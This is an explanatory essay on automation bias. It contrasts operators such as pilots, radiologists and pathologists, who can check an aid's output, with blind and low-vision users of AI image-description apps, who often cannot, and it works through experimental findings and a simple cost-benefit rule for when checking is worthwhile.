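# Automation bias among users who cannot check AI output

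## What automation bias is, and what it means to be unable to check

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for information oneself. Researchers began studying it among pilots in the early 1990s and have since found it among radiologists and other clinicians. In most of those studies, people could check the output against something else, such as a second instrument or the patient's scan. Many people who now use artificial intelligence (AI) have nothing to check its output against. The clearest example is blind and low-vision people who ask an AI app what is in front of them, because they usually cannot see it for themselves.

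In *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, Hildebrandt (2026) describes a woman with a visual impairment who photographs two almost identical medicine boxes with her phone. An app names one of them as the medicine she needs, and she takes that box, but later she double-checks and finds that the app was wrong. The story has no name or source, so it is probably an illustration, but similar events do occur. In a two-week diary study of 20 blind and low-vision people, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found answers that confused a dose of 100 mg with one of 200 mg. In the survey behind *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), one respondent caught an error because the app "told me a name of medicine I knew I never had". Another noticed that a prescription was taking far too long to finish,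 and phoned the pharmacy.

Hildebrandt does not say how the woman double-checked, though finding a way to check was most of the difficulty. Looking at the box again could not help her, so she needed a pharmacist, a neighbour or some other source outside the app.

### The definition and what it takes for granted

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked together on cockpit automation, wrote the standard definition of automation bias. They define it as treating automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring). A heuristic is a mental shortcut. An automated cue is any signal from an aid, which is any automated system that gives a person information or advice, such as a cockpit warning or an AI description of a photograph.

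The word "replacement" implies that the person could have searched for information. Participants could do so in Skitka's experiment, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Her student participants steered a simulated aircraft on a screen that also showed four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. Skitka told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty advice, and that every other instrument was always 100% accurate. So when the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, the correct response was clear, and she could score following the aid as an error. Without the gauges, she could not have told whether following the aid showed bias.

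In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) turn the assumption into an explicit condition, holding that contradicting evidence is part of the concept itself. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction from an automated navigation system may show automation bias if the flight instruments visibly contradict it, but not if no contradicting evidence is available. They also separate a weak form, in which people never consult evidence that was within easy reach, from a strong form, in which people know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Neither form fits the woman with the two boxes, because she had no access to the evidence printed on the cardboard in her hand.

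*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses a looser definition: the bias is a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and the danger grows when people favour its output "even in the face of contradictory information". Contradictory information makes the bias more dangerous under this definition, whereas Jovchevski and colleagues require it for the bias to exist at all. Under the looser definition, the woman could be biased if she relied on the app more than it deserved.

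### Errors, trust and reliance

Mosier and Skitka distinguish two errors that the bias can produce. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, as when a pilot leaves a drift in altitude uncorrected because no alert sounded. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong output, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an automated checklist recommended it.

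Both errors have counterparts among users of AI descriptions, if we drop the requirement that other evidence was available. The woman who took the wrong box made a commission error. Someone who photographs a ready meal, hears the correct brand and flavour, and never hears about the nuts makes an omission error. Users' reports suggest that omission errors may be more common. Respondents in *It's trained by non-disabled people* rated how often they met various errors in product captions, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Captions that were accurate but lacked critical information had the highest mean rating, 3.82. However, people can only rate errors they have discovered, and missing details are hard to discover.

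Complacency means monitoring an aid less than the situation requires, usually because it has worked well so far. A cook who stops feeling for the notch on the oven dial after months of correct readings from an app has become complacent. Jovchevski and colleagues think the weak form of automation bias closely resembles complacency.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. A user trusts an app when she expects it to get the colour of a shirt right, and relies on it when she wears the shirt to an interview because of what it told her. Lee and See (2004) add that reliance is a matter of degree in *Trust in Automation*, a review that shaped much of the later research. They write in the abstract that trust has its main influence when people cannot fully understand the automation. Nearly everyone who uses a modern AI model is in that position.

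Trust often leads to reliance. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) cites earlier research in which blind users began to use a description app for high-stakes matters, such as medical records, as their trust in it grew. But people can also rely on a tool without trusting it. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision users of generative AI in the United States. Some avoided products from companies they distrusted, while others used such products anyway when nothing else was accessible. The second group's reliance was compelled, meaning that it came from having no alternative rather than from trust. An observer who saw only the behaviour would easily mistake it for confidence.

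Calibrated trust rises and falls with the accuracy of the output. A user with well-calibrated trust might accept an app's word on the colour of a shirt but phone the pharmacy about a dose. To develop that trust, she needs to find out when the app was wrong, so being unable to check can keep her trust miscalibrated. Participants in the diary study rated their trust after each use, and the few low ratings typically came when they had verified the answer at once, by acting on it or by asking a sighted person. One man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese. The app found none, but a friend standing nearby could see it. Without the friend, he would have had no reason to give the answer a low rating.

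### Accepting a false answer and relying too much

Over-reliance means relying on an aid more than its accuracy and the stakes warrant, such as swallowing a tablet because an AI identified it from one blurred photograph. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as relying on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities, and counts accepting incorrect outputs as one form of it. Over-reliance and accepting an incorrect output usually occur together when the person could easily have checked, but they need to be distinguished when the person could not.

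Suppose an app identifies tins of soup correctly 98 times in 100 (the numbers are invented), and the only alternative is to ask a neighbour to come over. A blind man who uses the app every evening will open the wrong tin about twice in a hundred evenings. On those evenings he accepts a false output, but he does not over-rely, because 98% is accurate enough for soup and a wrong tin does him little harm. If he uses the same app on heart medication and it happens to be right, he has accepted a true output but may still have over-relied. Over-reliance depends on whether his decision was reasonable given what he could know and what was at stake, not on whether the output was correct.

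The number of false answers people accepted measures how exposed they are to the aid's mistakes, but not whether they decided badly. Judging their decisions also requires knowing how often the aid is right, how serious a mistake would be and what the alternative was. In Skitka's laboratory these questions were already settled, because participants always had accurate gauges on the same screen. People in a kitchen rarely have such a reliable way to check.

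People can also rely on automation too little. Lee and See call this disuse, in which people reject what the automation can do, and contrast it with misuse, which covers inappropriate reliance. The man who stops using the app after it misidentifies one tin gives up 98 correct answers in every hundred and has to call the neighbour again.

### When the check is cheap, costly or missing

An independent check is evidence about the same fact from a source other than the aid. Some users need far more effort than others to get it.

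A pilot can check whether the autopilot is holding the right height by glancing at the altimeter and the flight plan. An operator, meaning a trained person who works with an aid and also has other instruments or data, can often check the aid this easily.

If software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, the radiologist can check it by reading the whole image herself. But that takes the time and attention the software was supposed to save, and she has other patients waiting. Much of the argument about automation bias in medicine concerns people like her, who could check any one output but don't have time to check them all thoroughly.

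Someone who reads a translation from a language she does not know cannot check its accuracy while she is alone with the text. She can judge only whether it seems plausible. She will notice nonsense, but if a medicine leaflet warns against taking the tablets with food and the translation recommends taking them with food, nothing in the translated sentence will alert her to the error.

A blind user of image descriptions often cannot check them, depending on the fact in question and on who or what is nearby. She can smell whether milk is sour, and she may be able to tell a tin from a carton by touch or scan a barcode. These are proxy checks, indirect tests that stand in for inspecting the source, and they work only where the fact leaves some trace she can detect. She cannot, for example, tell two medicine boxes of the same size and shape apart by touch.

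Background knowledge can also help people check an answer. Dey and colleagues interviewed one person who caught an error in a measurement task because they already knew the subject, even though the system had given no sign of doubt. Dey and colleagues conclude that people have the least basis for judging an answer when they most need to ask.

Users can usually ask a sighted person instead, but participants in the same interviews connected their move from people to AI with independence and with being less of a burden on family and friends. They still preferred a human for financial, medical and navigation matters. That is a sensible policy, but as Dey and colleagues point out, it requires users to know in advance which questions will matter. In the product-caption survey, more than half of respondents verified captions with a sighted person "rarely" or less.

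Sometimes users discover an error only after they have acted on it. A participant in the diary study got a wrong seat number from the app and found out in the confusion of boarding a plane. The person whose prescription lasted too long found out from the date. Such discoveries can correct someone's trust for the next time, but they can't undo the doses already taken.

### Describing models and the people who use them

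A describing model is an AI model that takes an image or video and answers in words. Software converts the picture into numbers, which the model processes together with the text of the question. The model produces its answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation given the picture, the question and the words so far. It learned what is likely from training on huge collections of text and images. A sharp photograph largely determines the answer, but if glare covers the dose on a medicine label, the model can fill the gap just as fluently with a number that often follows that medicine's name.

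The underlying problem, according to Hildebrandt, is that training rewards the most likely response and does not teach the model to judge whether it has enough information. A model can decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. But when the model in the diary study refused to read text, it was mostly because it had classed the content as sensitive, and it tended to give a confident answer when text was unreadable. That model, an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, is now old, but newer models still make elementary visual mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists counting the objects in an image among the tasks with which leading systems struggle.

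Blind people reach such models through several kinds of product:

- Phone apps made for them, such as Microsoft's Seeing AI, Envision, and Be My AI, which belongs to the volunteer service Be My Eyes. The user takes a photo, hears a description and can usually ask follow-up questions.
- General chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. *(Computer) Vision in Action* notes a shift towards their live voice modes, in which the user talks while the camera runs.
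- Smart glasses with a camera, such as the Ray-Ban models that carry Meta AI, which leave the hands free for a cane or a guide dog.

Live human help is still available alongside them. Be My Eyes connects callers to sighted volunteers by video, and Aira offers a similar service with remote assistants. Of the 20 people in the diary study, 19 used Seeing AI, 18 used Be My Eyes or Be My AI, and 11 used Aira.

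The figures on how blind people use these products come from small groups. Seven of the 19 people Dey and colleagues interviewed used generative AI several times a day. Participants in the diary study recorded 551 uses in two weeks, about two-thirds of them in homes. The most common stated goal was identifying an object (21% of uses, adjusted for heavy users), followed by reading text, numbers or graphics (14%). One use in six involved sensitive content such as medical or financial papers or people's faces. The researchers had asked participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, but people still asked it to identify medicines and confirm doses. Both studies recruited only people who already used these products, so neither shows how many blind people do. Daily reminders probably raised the number of uses recorded in the diary study.

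A person with several AI apps on her phone may have fewer independent checks than she thinks. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that Seeing AI and Be My AI have both used GPT-4-type models. Someone who gives both apps the same photo may therefore be consulting closely related models, or even the same model twice, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. Asking a follow-up question within one app is an even weaker check. The researchers' app, which imitated the commercial ones, sent the original photo and the whole conversation back to the model with every new message. If the model had misread a blurred label, a user who asked whether it was sure would get an answer based on the same blurred photo and the earlier mistake.

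## What experiments with pilots, clinicians and other operators found

In the classic experiments on automation bias, participants could check the aid against information about as reliable as a pilot's altimeter, and many still followed the aid when it was wrong. The proportion who did so varies widely with the task, the participants and how the researchers counted.

### Pilots and a fire that was not there

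Modern airliners show most flight information on computer screens, an arrangement known as a glass cockpit. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had glass-cockpit pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. One of the false messages warned of an engine fire. The pilots could check this warning against several other indicators, which change in a real fire but had not changed in the simulator.

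Pilots who shut the engine down said afterwards that several indicators had confirmed the fire. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this false recollection phantom memory and reports it from both the 1998 experiment and a later one with air crews. She thinks experience may contribute to it, since pilots who know what an engine fire looks like also know which signs to expect and may "see" them.

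Phantom memory makes pilots' own accounts a weak guide to how often they check. These pilots believed they had evidence of the fire, and an accident investigator who had only their testimony would probably have believed it too. The finding doesn't show when the mistake arose. The pilots may have looked at the panel and seen what they expected, as Mosier interprets it, or they may never have looked and falsely remembered the indicators later, when they had to justify the shutdown.

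Even a pilot's ability to check is limited. In cloud or darkness, pilots cannot find the aircraft's position by looking out of the window, so they have to read the displays carefully to make sure they agree with each other and with what should be happening at that stage of the flight. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg. According to the account that Mosier quotes, the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had the flight computer in a different mode, in which the setting "–33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The automation did what the crew had told it to do and gave no false advice. The mistake was visible on the panel, but the setting looked almost right.

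Pilots notice conflicting information at least some of the time. In a 2007 study by Mosier and others, pilots who saw contradictory indicators took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, pilots searched less thoroughly and made less accurate diagnoses.

### The same task with and without an aid

Pilots also overlook things without automation, so measuring how many errors an aid causes requires a comparison group that does the same task without it. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made this comparison in the experiment with the perfectly accurate gauges, published in 1999. Each of 80 undergraduates flew eight short flights containing 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map, and had to press the right button each time. Half of them had an aid, which gave no instruction at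 six events and an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted at six others.

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without an aid missed 0.18, or 3%. Skitka counted any response, right or wrong, as noticing the event, so a miss means the student did not respond at all. Her discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but her mean works out at 59%.

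The aided students also carried out an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one student carried out none of them, and nearly a quarter carried out all six. Yet they did not believe the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

Skitka tested 144 more students to see whether a second person would help prevent these errors. Some flew alone and others flew in pairs, where the co-pilot watched the same displays while doing multiplication problems. The pairs did no better than individuals. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Only a warning about the two types of error helped, and it reduced only commission errors, in which participants followed wrong instructions. A parallel NASA study with professional pilots also found automation bias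 in two-person crews, but it had no single pilots for comparison.

The participants were students earning course credit, and their mistakes had no real consequences. People might be more careful when the stakes are real. But the gauges were in view, so checking was about as easy as it can be.

### Radiologists and suggestions about mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on mammograms and leaves the decision to the person reading the image. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 film readers the software's output for 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and asked whether to recall each woman for further tests. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without that output.

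The readers with CAD caught a smaller share of the cancers than the readers without it, although both groups had everything they needed in the films. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark, so these misses were omission errors.

There are two reasons for caution. The comparison used different readers from two separate studies, who may have differed in skill, and Alberdi and colleagues themselves wrote only of "possible" automation bias. They also chose cases so that the software was wrong on half of the cancers. A reader who assumed it worked about as well as usual could reasonably have taken a missing mark as some evidence that the film was clear. That reader would have misjudged how reliable the software was on these films, which is different from not bothering to look.

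According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gives the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image they saw a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

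| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are very large, even though the participants read mammograms for a living and had the images in front of them. But the table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have done with no suggestion. Part of each drop may be the loss of help from a right suggestion rather than harm from a wrong one, and the figures don't separate the two. In a real clinic, radiologists would learn of some of the product's mistakes and might come to distrust it if it was wrong 12 times in 40.

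### Heart tracings, prescriptions and diagnoses

Some errors caused by automation bias reach patients, which laboratory studies can't show. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, clinicians in one study accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The clinicians could have read the electrocardiogram themselves. The article also cites a study of electronic prescribing in which wrong software alerts increased prescribing errors overall.

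A gauge reading or a mark on a film comes without an argument, whereas a language model gives its advice in fluent prose. In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who received flawed advice from a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. The physicians could check the advice against the details of the case and their own training.

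Random assignment addresses the concern that the groups differed from the start, which remains for the early mammography result. Of all the aids in these experiments, a language model is also the most similar to the apps that describe photographs for blind people. But the trial does not show that prose misleads people more than a number or a mark would. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this greater risk from prose as a plausible concern that none of the studies it covers had tested directly.

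### Counting reversed judgements

Someone who gives a wrong answer alongside a wrong aid might have given the same answer alone. In a 2012 systematic review, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt proposed a stricter measure. The researcher records a person's judgement first without the aid and then with it, and counts the cases, called negative consultations, in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement.

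*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that Goddard's review found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical fields. The review drew on five clinical studies of this kind, mostly about yes-or-no choices that did not involve images. *Stuck on Suggestions* also cites a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which found that wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, clinicians who would make 20 mistakes in 100 cases without the system would make about 25 when its advice was wrong.

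Rosbach and colleagues then applied the measure to pathology. Their 28 participants were nearly all practising pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a real AI system. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because it had been trained on only one of the three collections the images came from.

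The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it put the sample on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that one common DNA test requires. If a pathologist overestimates the share in a sample below that minimum, the test can miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

The experts made 560 estimates with the AI's help. In 67 of them, they moved from their own earlier estimate to the AI's side of the threshold, which corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. Rosbach and colleagues report the rate of automation bias as about 7%, which is 38 of the 560 estimates.

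That 7% could overstate the AI's effect. People who judge the same slide twice often give different answers, and pathologists disagree widely about tumour percentages. Some experts whose first estimate was 23% would have said 27% two weeks later without the AI. The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided, so there is no way to subtract these cases.

However, 7% understates how often experts who were initially correct gave way to wrong advice, because the 560 estimates include all those for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

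The choice of denominator also explains part of the gap between this study of pathologists and the mammography study with simulated AI. Dratsch's table reports wrong suggestions separately, and these made up 30% of the main set of 40 mammograms. Averaged over the whole set, the drop of 37 percentage points among very experienced radiologists is about 11 correct grades lost per 100 mammograms, and the drop among inexperienced radiologists is about 18. Both are larger than the pathologists' 7 per 100, but the two studies are much closer than a comparison of 80%, 20% and 7% would suggest.

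Reversals also miss smaller movements. If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 80% and the expert settles on 60%, no threshold has been crossed, but the AI has clearly had an influence. Researchers capture this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Here the weight is (60 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

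Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that ignores the direction of each change, so it always lies between 0 and 1. This is convenient for statistics but can mislead. An expert who started at 40%, saw the AI's 80% and then dropped to 30% would score 0.17, as though she had followed the advice a little. The average score was 0.51. A separate statistical model that accounts for direction gave the experts' own first estimates a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44.

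This isn't obviously bias, since it is sensible to average two independent estimates that are about equally good, which gives the AI a weight of 0.5. It looks worse that the experts still moved towards the AI when its estimate was further from the truth than their own. They moved less in those cases, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. A 10-second countdown raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. It did not cause more reversals, but the wrong estimates that resulted from reversals were further off.

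All these measures compare a person's judgement before and after using the aid. A pathologist can estimate tumour cells without the aid, but a blind person cannot judge a photograph before the aid describes it, so researchers have to use a different measure with blind users.

### How far expertise protects people

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists graded more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of them wrong. When the suggestion was right, they did just as well as the others, so they were better at spotting bad suggestions, not just more likely to reject suggestions in general.

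In their pathology study, Rosbach and colleagues grouped participants into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. Reliance on the AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 with each band. But this measure counts movement towards both good and bad advice. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, experienced participants who stick to their own estimates reject the AI's corrections as well as its mistakes. The same ambiguity applies to an earlier study they cite, by Dreiseitl and Binder (2005), in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision aid disagreed.

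Pathologists who felt surer of their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt surer when using it relied on it more. On average, participants felt surer with the AI than without it. An expert's confidence while using an aid is therefore a weak safeguard, because it may come partly from the aid.

Mosier thinks that experience can do harm among pilots, as the remembered fire indicators suggest. The difference may be that a radiologist's skill is reading the image that contradicts the aid, whereas a pilot's skill includes knowing which signs usually appear together, so one false warning can bring the others to mind.

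### Better on average, with new mistakes

People also ignore good advice. Research cited by Rosbach and colleagues found that people move on average only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice, when 50% would often serve them better. They seem to give more weight to advice from an algorithm, moving about 45% of the way in one set of experiments. The pathologists went against their first estimate to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 cases, and Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept contradictory suggestions, whether or not the AI was right. In the simulated-AI study, the radiologists misgraded about a fifth of the mammograms even when the correct grade was on the screen.

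Aids often improve overall results, too. In a 2023 study described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, 40 clinicians checked knee MRI scans for a torn ligament. Their accuracy was 87.2% alone and 96.4% with AI. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining 3.6 mistakes in 100 to automation bias. That is fewer than 2 in 100, whereas the clinicians made nearly 13 in 100 without AI.

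Skitka's students also did better with the aid, averaging 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 without it. On the 88 events for which the aid was right, the aided students averaged about 11 more correct responses than the others (83.0 compared with 71.9). On the 12 events for which it was silent or wrong, they averaged about 6 fewer.

The aid alone was right 88 times out of 100, and students using it did hardly better. They could have scored perfectly, because the screen also showed accurate gauges.

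The same figures give a rough idea of how good an aid has to be before it is worth having. The aided students were right on 94% of events when the aid was right and on 47% when it was not. If the aid is right on a share *p* of events, their expected accuracy is

0.94 × *p* + 0.47 × (1 − *p*)

This equals the unaided students' 83.7% when *p* is about 0.77. Below that, they would have done better without the aid. The calculation assumes that people would treat a worse aid as they treated this one, which is doubtful, since they would probably notice some of its failures and check more. It also holds only for people who can do the task reasonably well alone. The lower someone's unaided accuracy, the less reliable an aid can be and still help.

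Pathologists also improved on average. Without time pressure, their estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points unaided and 11.7 with the AI. But when they moved an estimate across the 25% treatment threshold to agree with the AI, they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38 cases and did the reverse in 29. Estimates can get closer to the truth on most slides and still fall on the wrong side of the threshold on the slides where that decides the treatment. An average combines the decisions a computer improves with those it makes worse, a problem that *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) examined in mammography.

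## Why operators who could check often do not

The students in Skitka's experiment could have caught every mistake their aid made by reading the gauges on the same screen, but they were also steering an aircraft. Most explanations of automation bias start from the fact that someone with several tasks cannot watch all of them all the time.

### Attention

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Researchers had usually treated the two as separate problems. Complacency appears when an operator's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The operator attends to the manual tasks and leaves the automation alone, which is usually sensible, since people automate a task to be free for others. If the automation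 then works, the operator has a little less reason to check it next time.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reported an early experiment on the benefits and drawbacks of automating tasks. In it, 24 young adults did three tasks on one screen: keeping a target centred with a joystick, watching four gauges for abnormal readings, and pumping fuel between tanks. For 18 of them, software took over one of the tasks for ten minutes at a time. With one task automated, people steered more accurately and reacted faster to the gauges, though the advantage shrank with practice.

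The software also made occasional small slips, such as letting the target drift, which the researchers had asked participants to note and report afterwards. Participants reported half of the slips in steering, 40% of those in gauge monitoring and 25% of those in fuel management. They reported from memory, so they may have noticed some slips and forgotten them.

Attention can also fail when a person is looking in the right place. People's own accounts, such as those of the pilots with phantom memories, cannot show when this has happened, so Manzey and his colleagues recorded what people consulted. Participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The readings stayed hidden until participants opened them, so the computer could log everything they examined before accepting a diagnosis.

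In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 participants used a diagnostic aid and opened fewer readings than they needed to verify its diagnoses. Those who acted on a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked less than the others. Poor checking did not always lead to an error, because the aid was usually right. In 2012, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch reported that participants made commission errors, meaning they followed the aid when it was wrong, in two ways. Some had not finished checking. Others had opened the contradicting readings and followed the aid anyway, apparently because they discounted what they saw.

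That result is a problem for remedies that only show operators the right information. It also falls between the weak and strong forms of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish, because someone who opens a reading without taking in its meaning has consulted the evidence but doesn't really know of it.

### A steady record

Another experiment in the 1992 report tested how an aid's past performance affects monitoring. A new group of 24 adults, aged 19 to 43, did the steering and fuel tasks by hand while software monitored the gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. When the software detected a fault, it turned on a red light and fixed the fault. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer and press a key. Participants knew that the software was not completely reliable and that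 catching its misses was their job.

One group had an aid with constant reliability. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) for half of this group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. The second group's aid alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

The groups had done about equally well when they watched the gauges themselves. With the software on, their performance differed from the second block onwards. After the fourth block, people with the alternating aid were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection in the group with the constant aid stayed low. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-aid group improved but still did worse than the alternating-aid group.

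Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who proposed that people form a view of a device when they first use it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. An aid whose behavior keeps changing prevents the view from becoming fixed.

Within the constant group, people whose aid missed seven faults in every block did not differ significantly from people whose aid missed two, which the researchers had not expected. This suggests that the aid's consistent behaviour lulled them, and that the aid did not have to be especially accurate to do so. However, if the groups were of equal size, only six people had each version of the constant aid, and an experiment that small could easily miss a real difference.

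Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 participants. After about 20 minutes, they were substantially worse at detecting the software's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. People whose only task was monitoring caught the failures very efficiently in both cases. So constant reliability seems to impair detection only when operators have other tasks to shift their attention to.

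Both experiments used aids that failed every few minutes, whereas a modern autopilot may work for months without a fault. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in their 1992 report that complacency could limit how well people cope with a total failure even if the aid had been 99% to 100% reliable. That seems plausible, because rarer failures give people fewer reminders to look, but they tested only much less reliable aids.

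### Checks that are hard to do

Divided attention cannot be the whole explanation, because people also follow wrong advice when they have only one task. The pathologists who shifted their estimates towards the AI's wrong ones had only a single image to assess.

In *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), Lyell and Coiera found that automation bias can occur even when people are doing a single task. The prevailing view among human-factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, was that it occurs only when people are doing several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera searched for studies published between 1983 and 2015 and reviewed 40 of the 890 papers they found, six of them from health care. They rated each task for verification complexity, meaning how demanding it is to establish whether the aid is right. The single tasks that showed automation bias usually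 involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and their verification complexity was high.

A red warning light about fuel pressure has low verification complexity, because the operator only has to read the pressure gauge. A suggested diagnosis has high verification complexity. To check it, a physician has to weigh the symptoms, history and test results, which is nearly all the work of making the diagnosis without help. Lyell and Coiera think the common factor is cognitive load, the demand a task makes on a person's limited capacity to hold and combine information. Several easy tasks at once can produce a heavy load, and so can one hard task. This would explain why people who only had to watch four gauges did so well in 1993.

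The evidence for this idea is only suggestive. Lyell and Coiera compared studies that differed in many ways besides verification complexity, and few of the studies reported whether people made significantly more errors with the aid than a control group made without it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested the idea directly and found evidence against it. The experiment varied the complexity of the prescribing task and whether participants were interrupted. To the researchers' surprise, neither changed how many errors participants made when the software's alerts were missing or wrong. The complex prescriptions may not have been much harder to verify than the simple ones.

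Findings on time pressure also conflict. A deadline should increase load and therefore reliance, and it did in the pathology experiment. But Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on automation less when time was short. Perhaps this is because reading and weighing an aid's output also takes time, so in some tasks a hurried person does better to ignore it.

### A rule for when checking pays

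Attention, a steady record and difficulty each affect either how much effort a check takes or how much people expect to gain from it. A simple calculation shows when a check is worth the effort.

Suppose an aid is right with probability *p*. An operator gains *B* by acting on a right output and loses *C* by acting on a wrong one, and checking takes time and effort worth *k*. Assume for now that the check is perfect and that an operator who finds the output wrong does not act on it.

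A person who always follows the aid can expect, on average for each use,

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

A person who always checks acts only on the right outputs but pays for every check, so she can expect

*pB* − *k*

The term *pB* appears in both lines and cancels out. Checking is therefore better than following when

(1 − *p*)*C* > *k*

The left side is the average loss from wrong outputs that the person would otherwise have acted on. If it exceeds the cost of looking, she should look. With *B* = 10, *C* = 100 and *k* = 2, the results are:

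| Aid's accuracy (*p*) | Expected loss from wrong outputs | Value of following | Value of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | −1.0 | 7.0 | Check |
| 0.95 | 5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | Check |
| 0.98 | 2 | 7.8 | 7.8 | Equal |
| 0.99 | 1 | 8.9 | 7.9 | Follow |

If the check also reveals the correct answer, the person who checks also gains *B* when the output is wrong. The condition becomes (1 − *p*)(*B* + *C*) > *k*, and the break-even accuracy rises from 98% to about 98.2%.

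Suppose engineers improve an aid from 95% to 99% accuracy. In 1,000 uses, the old version made 50 mistakes, and its user caught all of them because she checked every time. The new version makes 10 mistakes, and its user acts on all of them because she has sensibly stopped checking. She is better off even though more errors go uncaught, with a total value of 8,900 instead of 7,500. Someone who looked only at those 10 errors might accuse her of automation bias, since a two-unit check would have prevented each one.

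Whether checking is worthwhile depends on who bears the loss. A radiologist spends her own time on a check, but the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed cancer. If she feels only a tenth of the loss, *C* is 10 for her instead of 100, and checking stops being worthwhile to her once the aid is 80% accurate. Counting the whole loss, she should keep checking until the aid is 98% accurate. She may therefore check too little to protect the patient, even if she correctly weighs her own time against her own share of the loss.

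Real checks are also imperfect. If a check catches only a share *d* of the wrong outputs, its benefit shrinks and the condition becomes

(1 − *p*)*dC* > *k*

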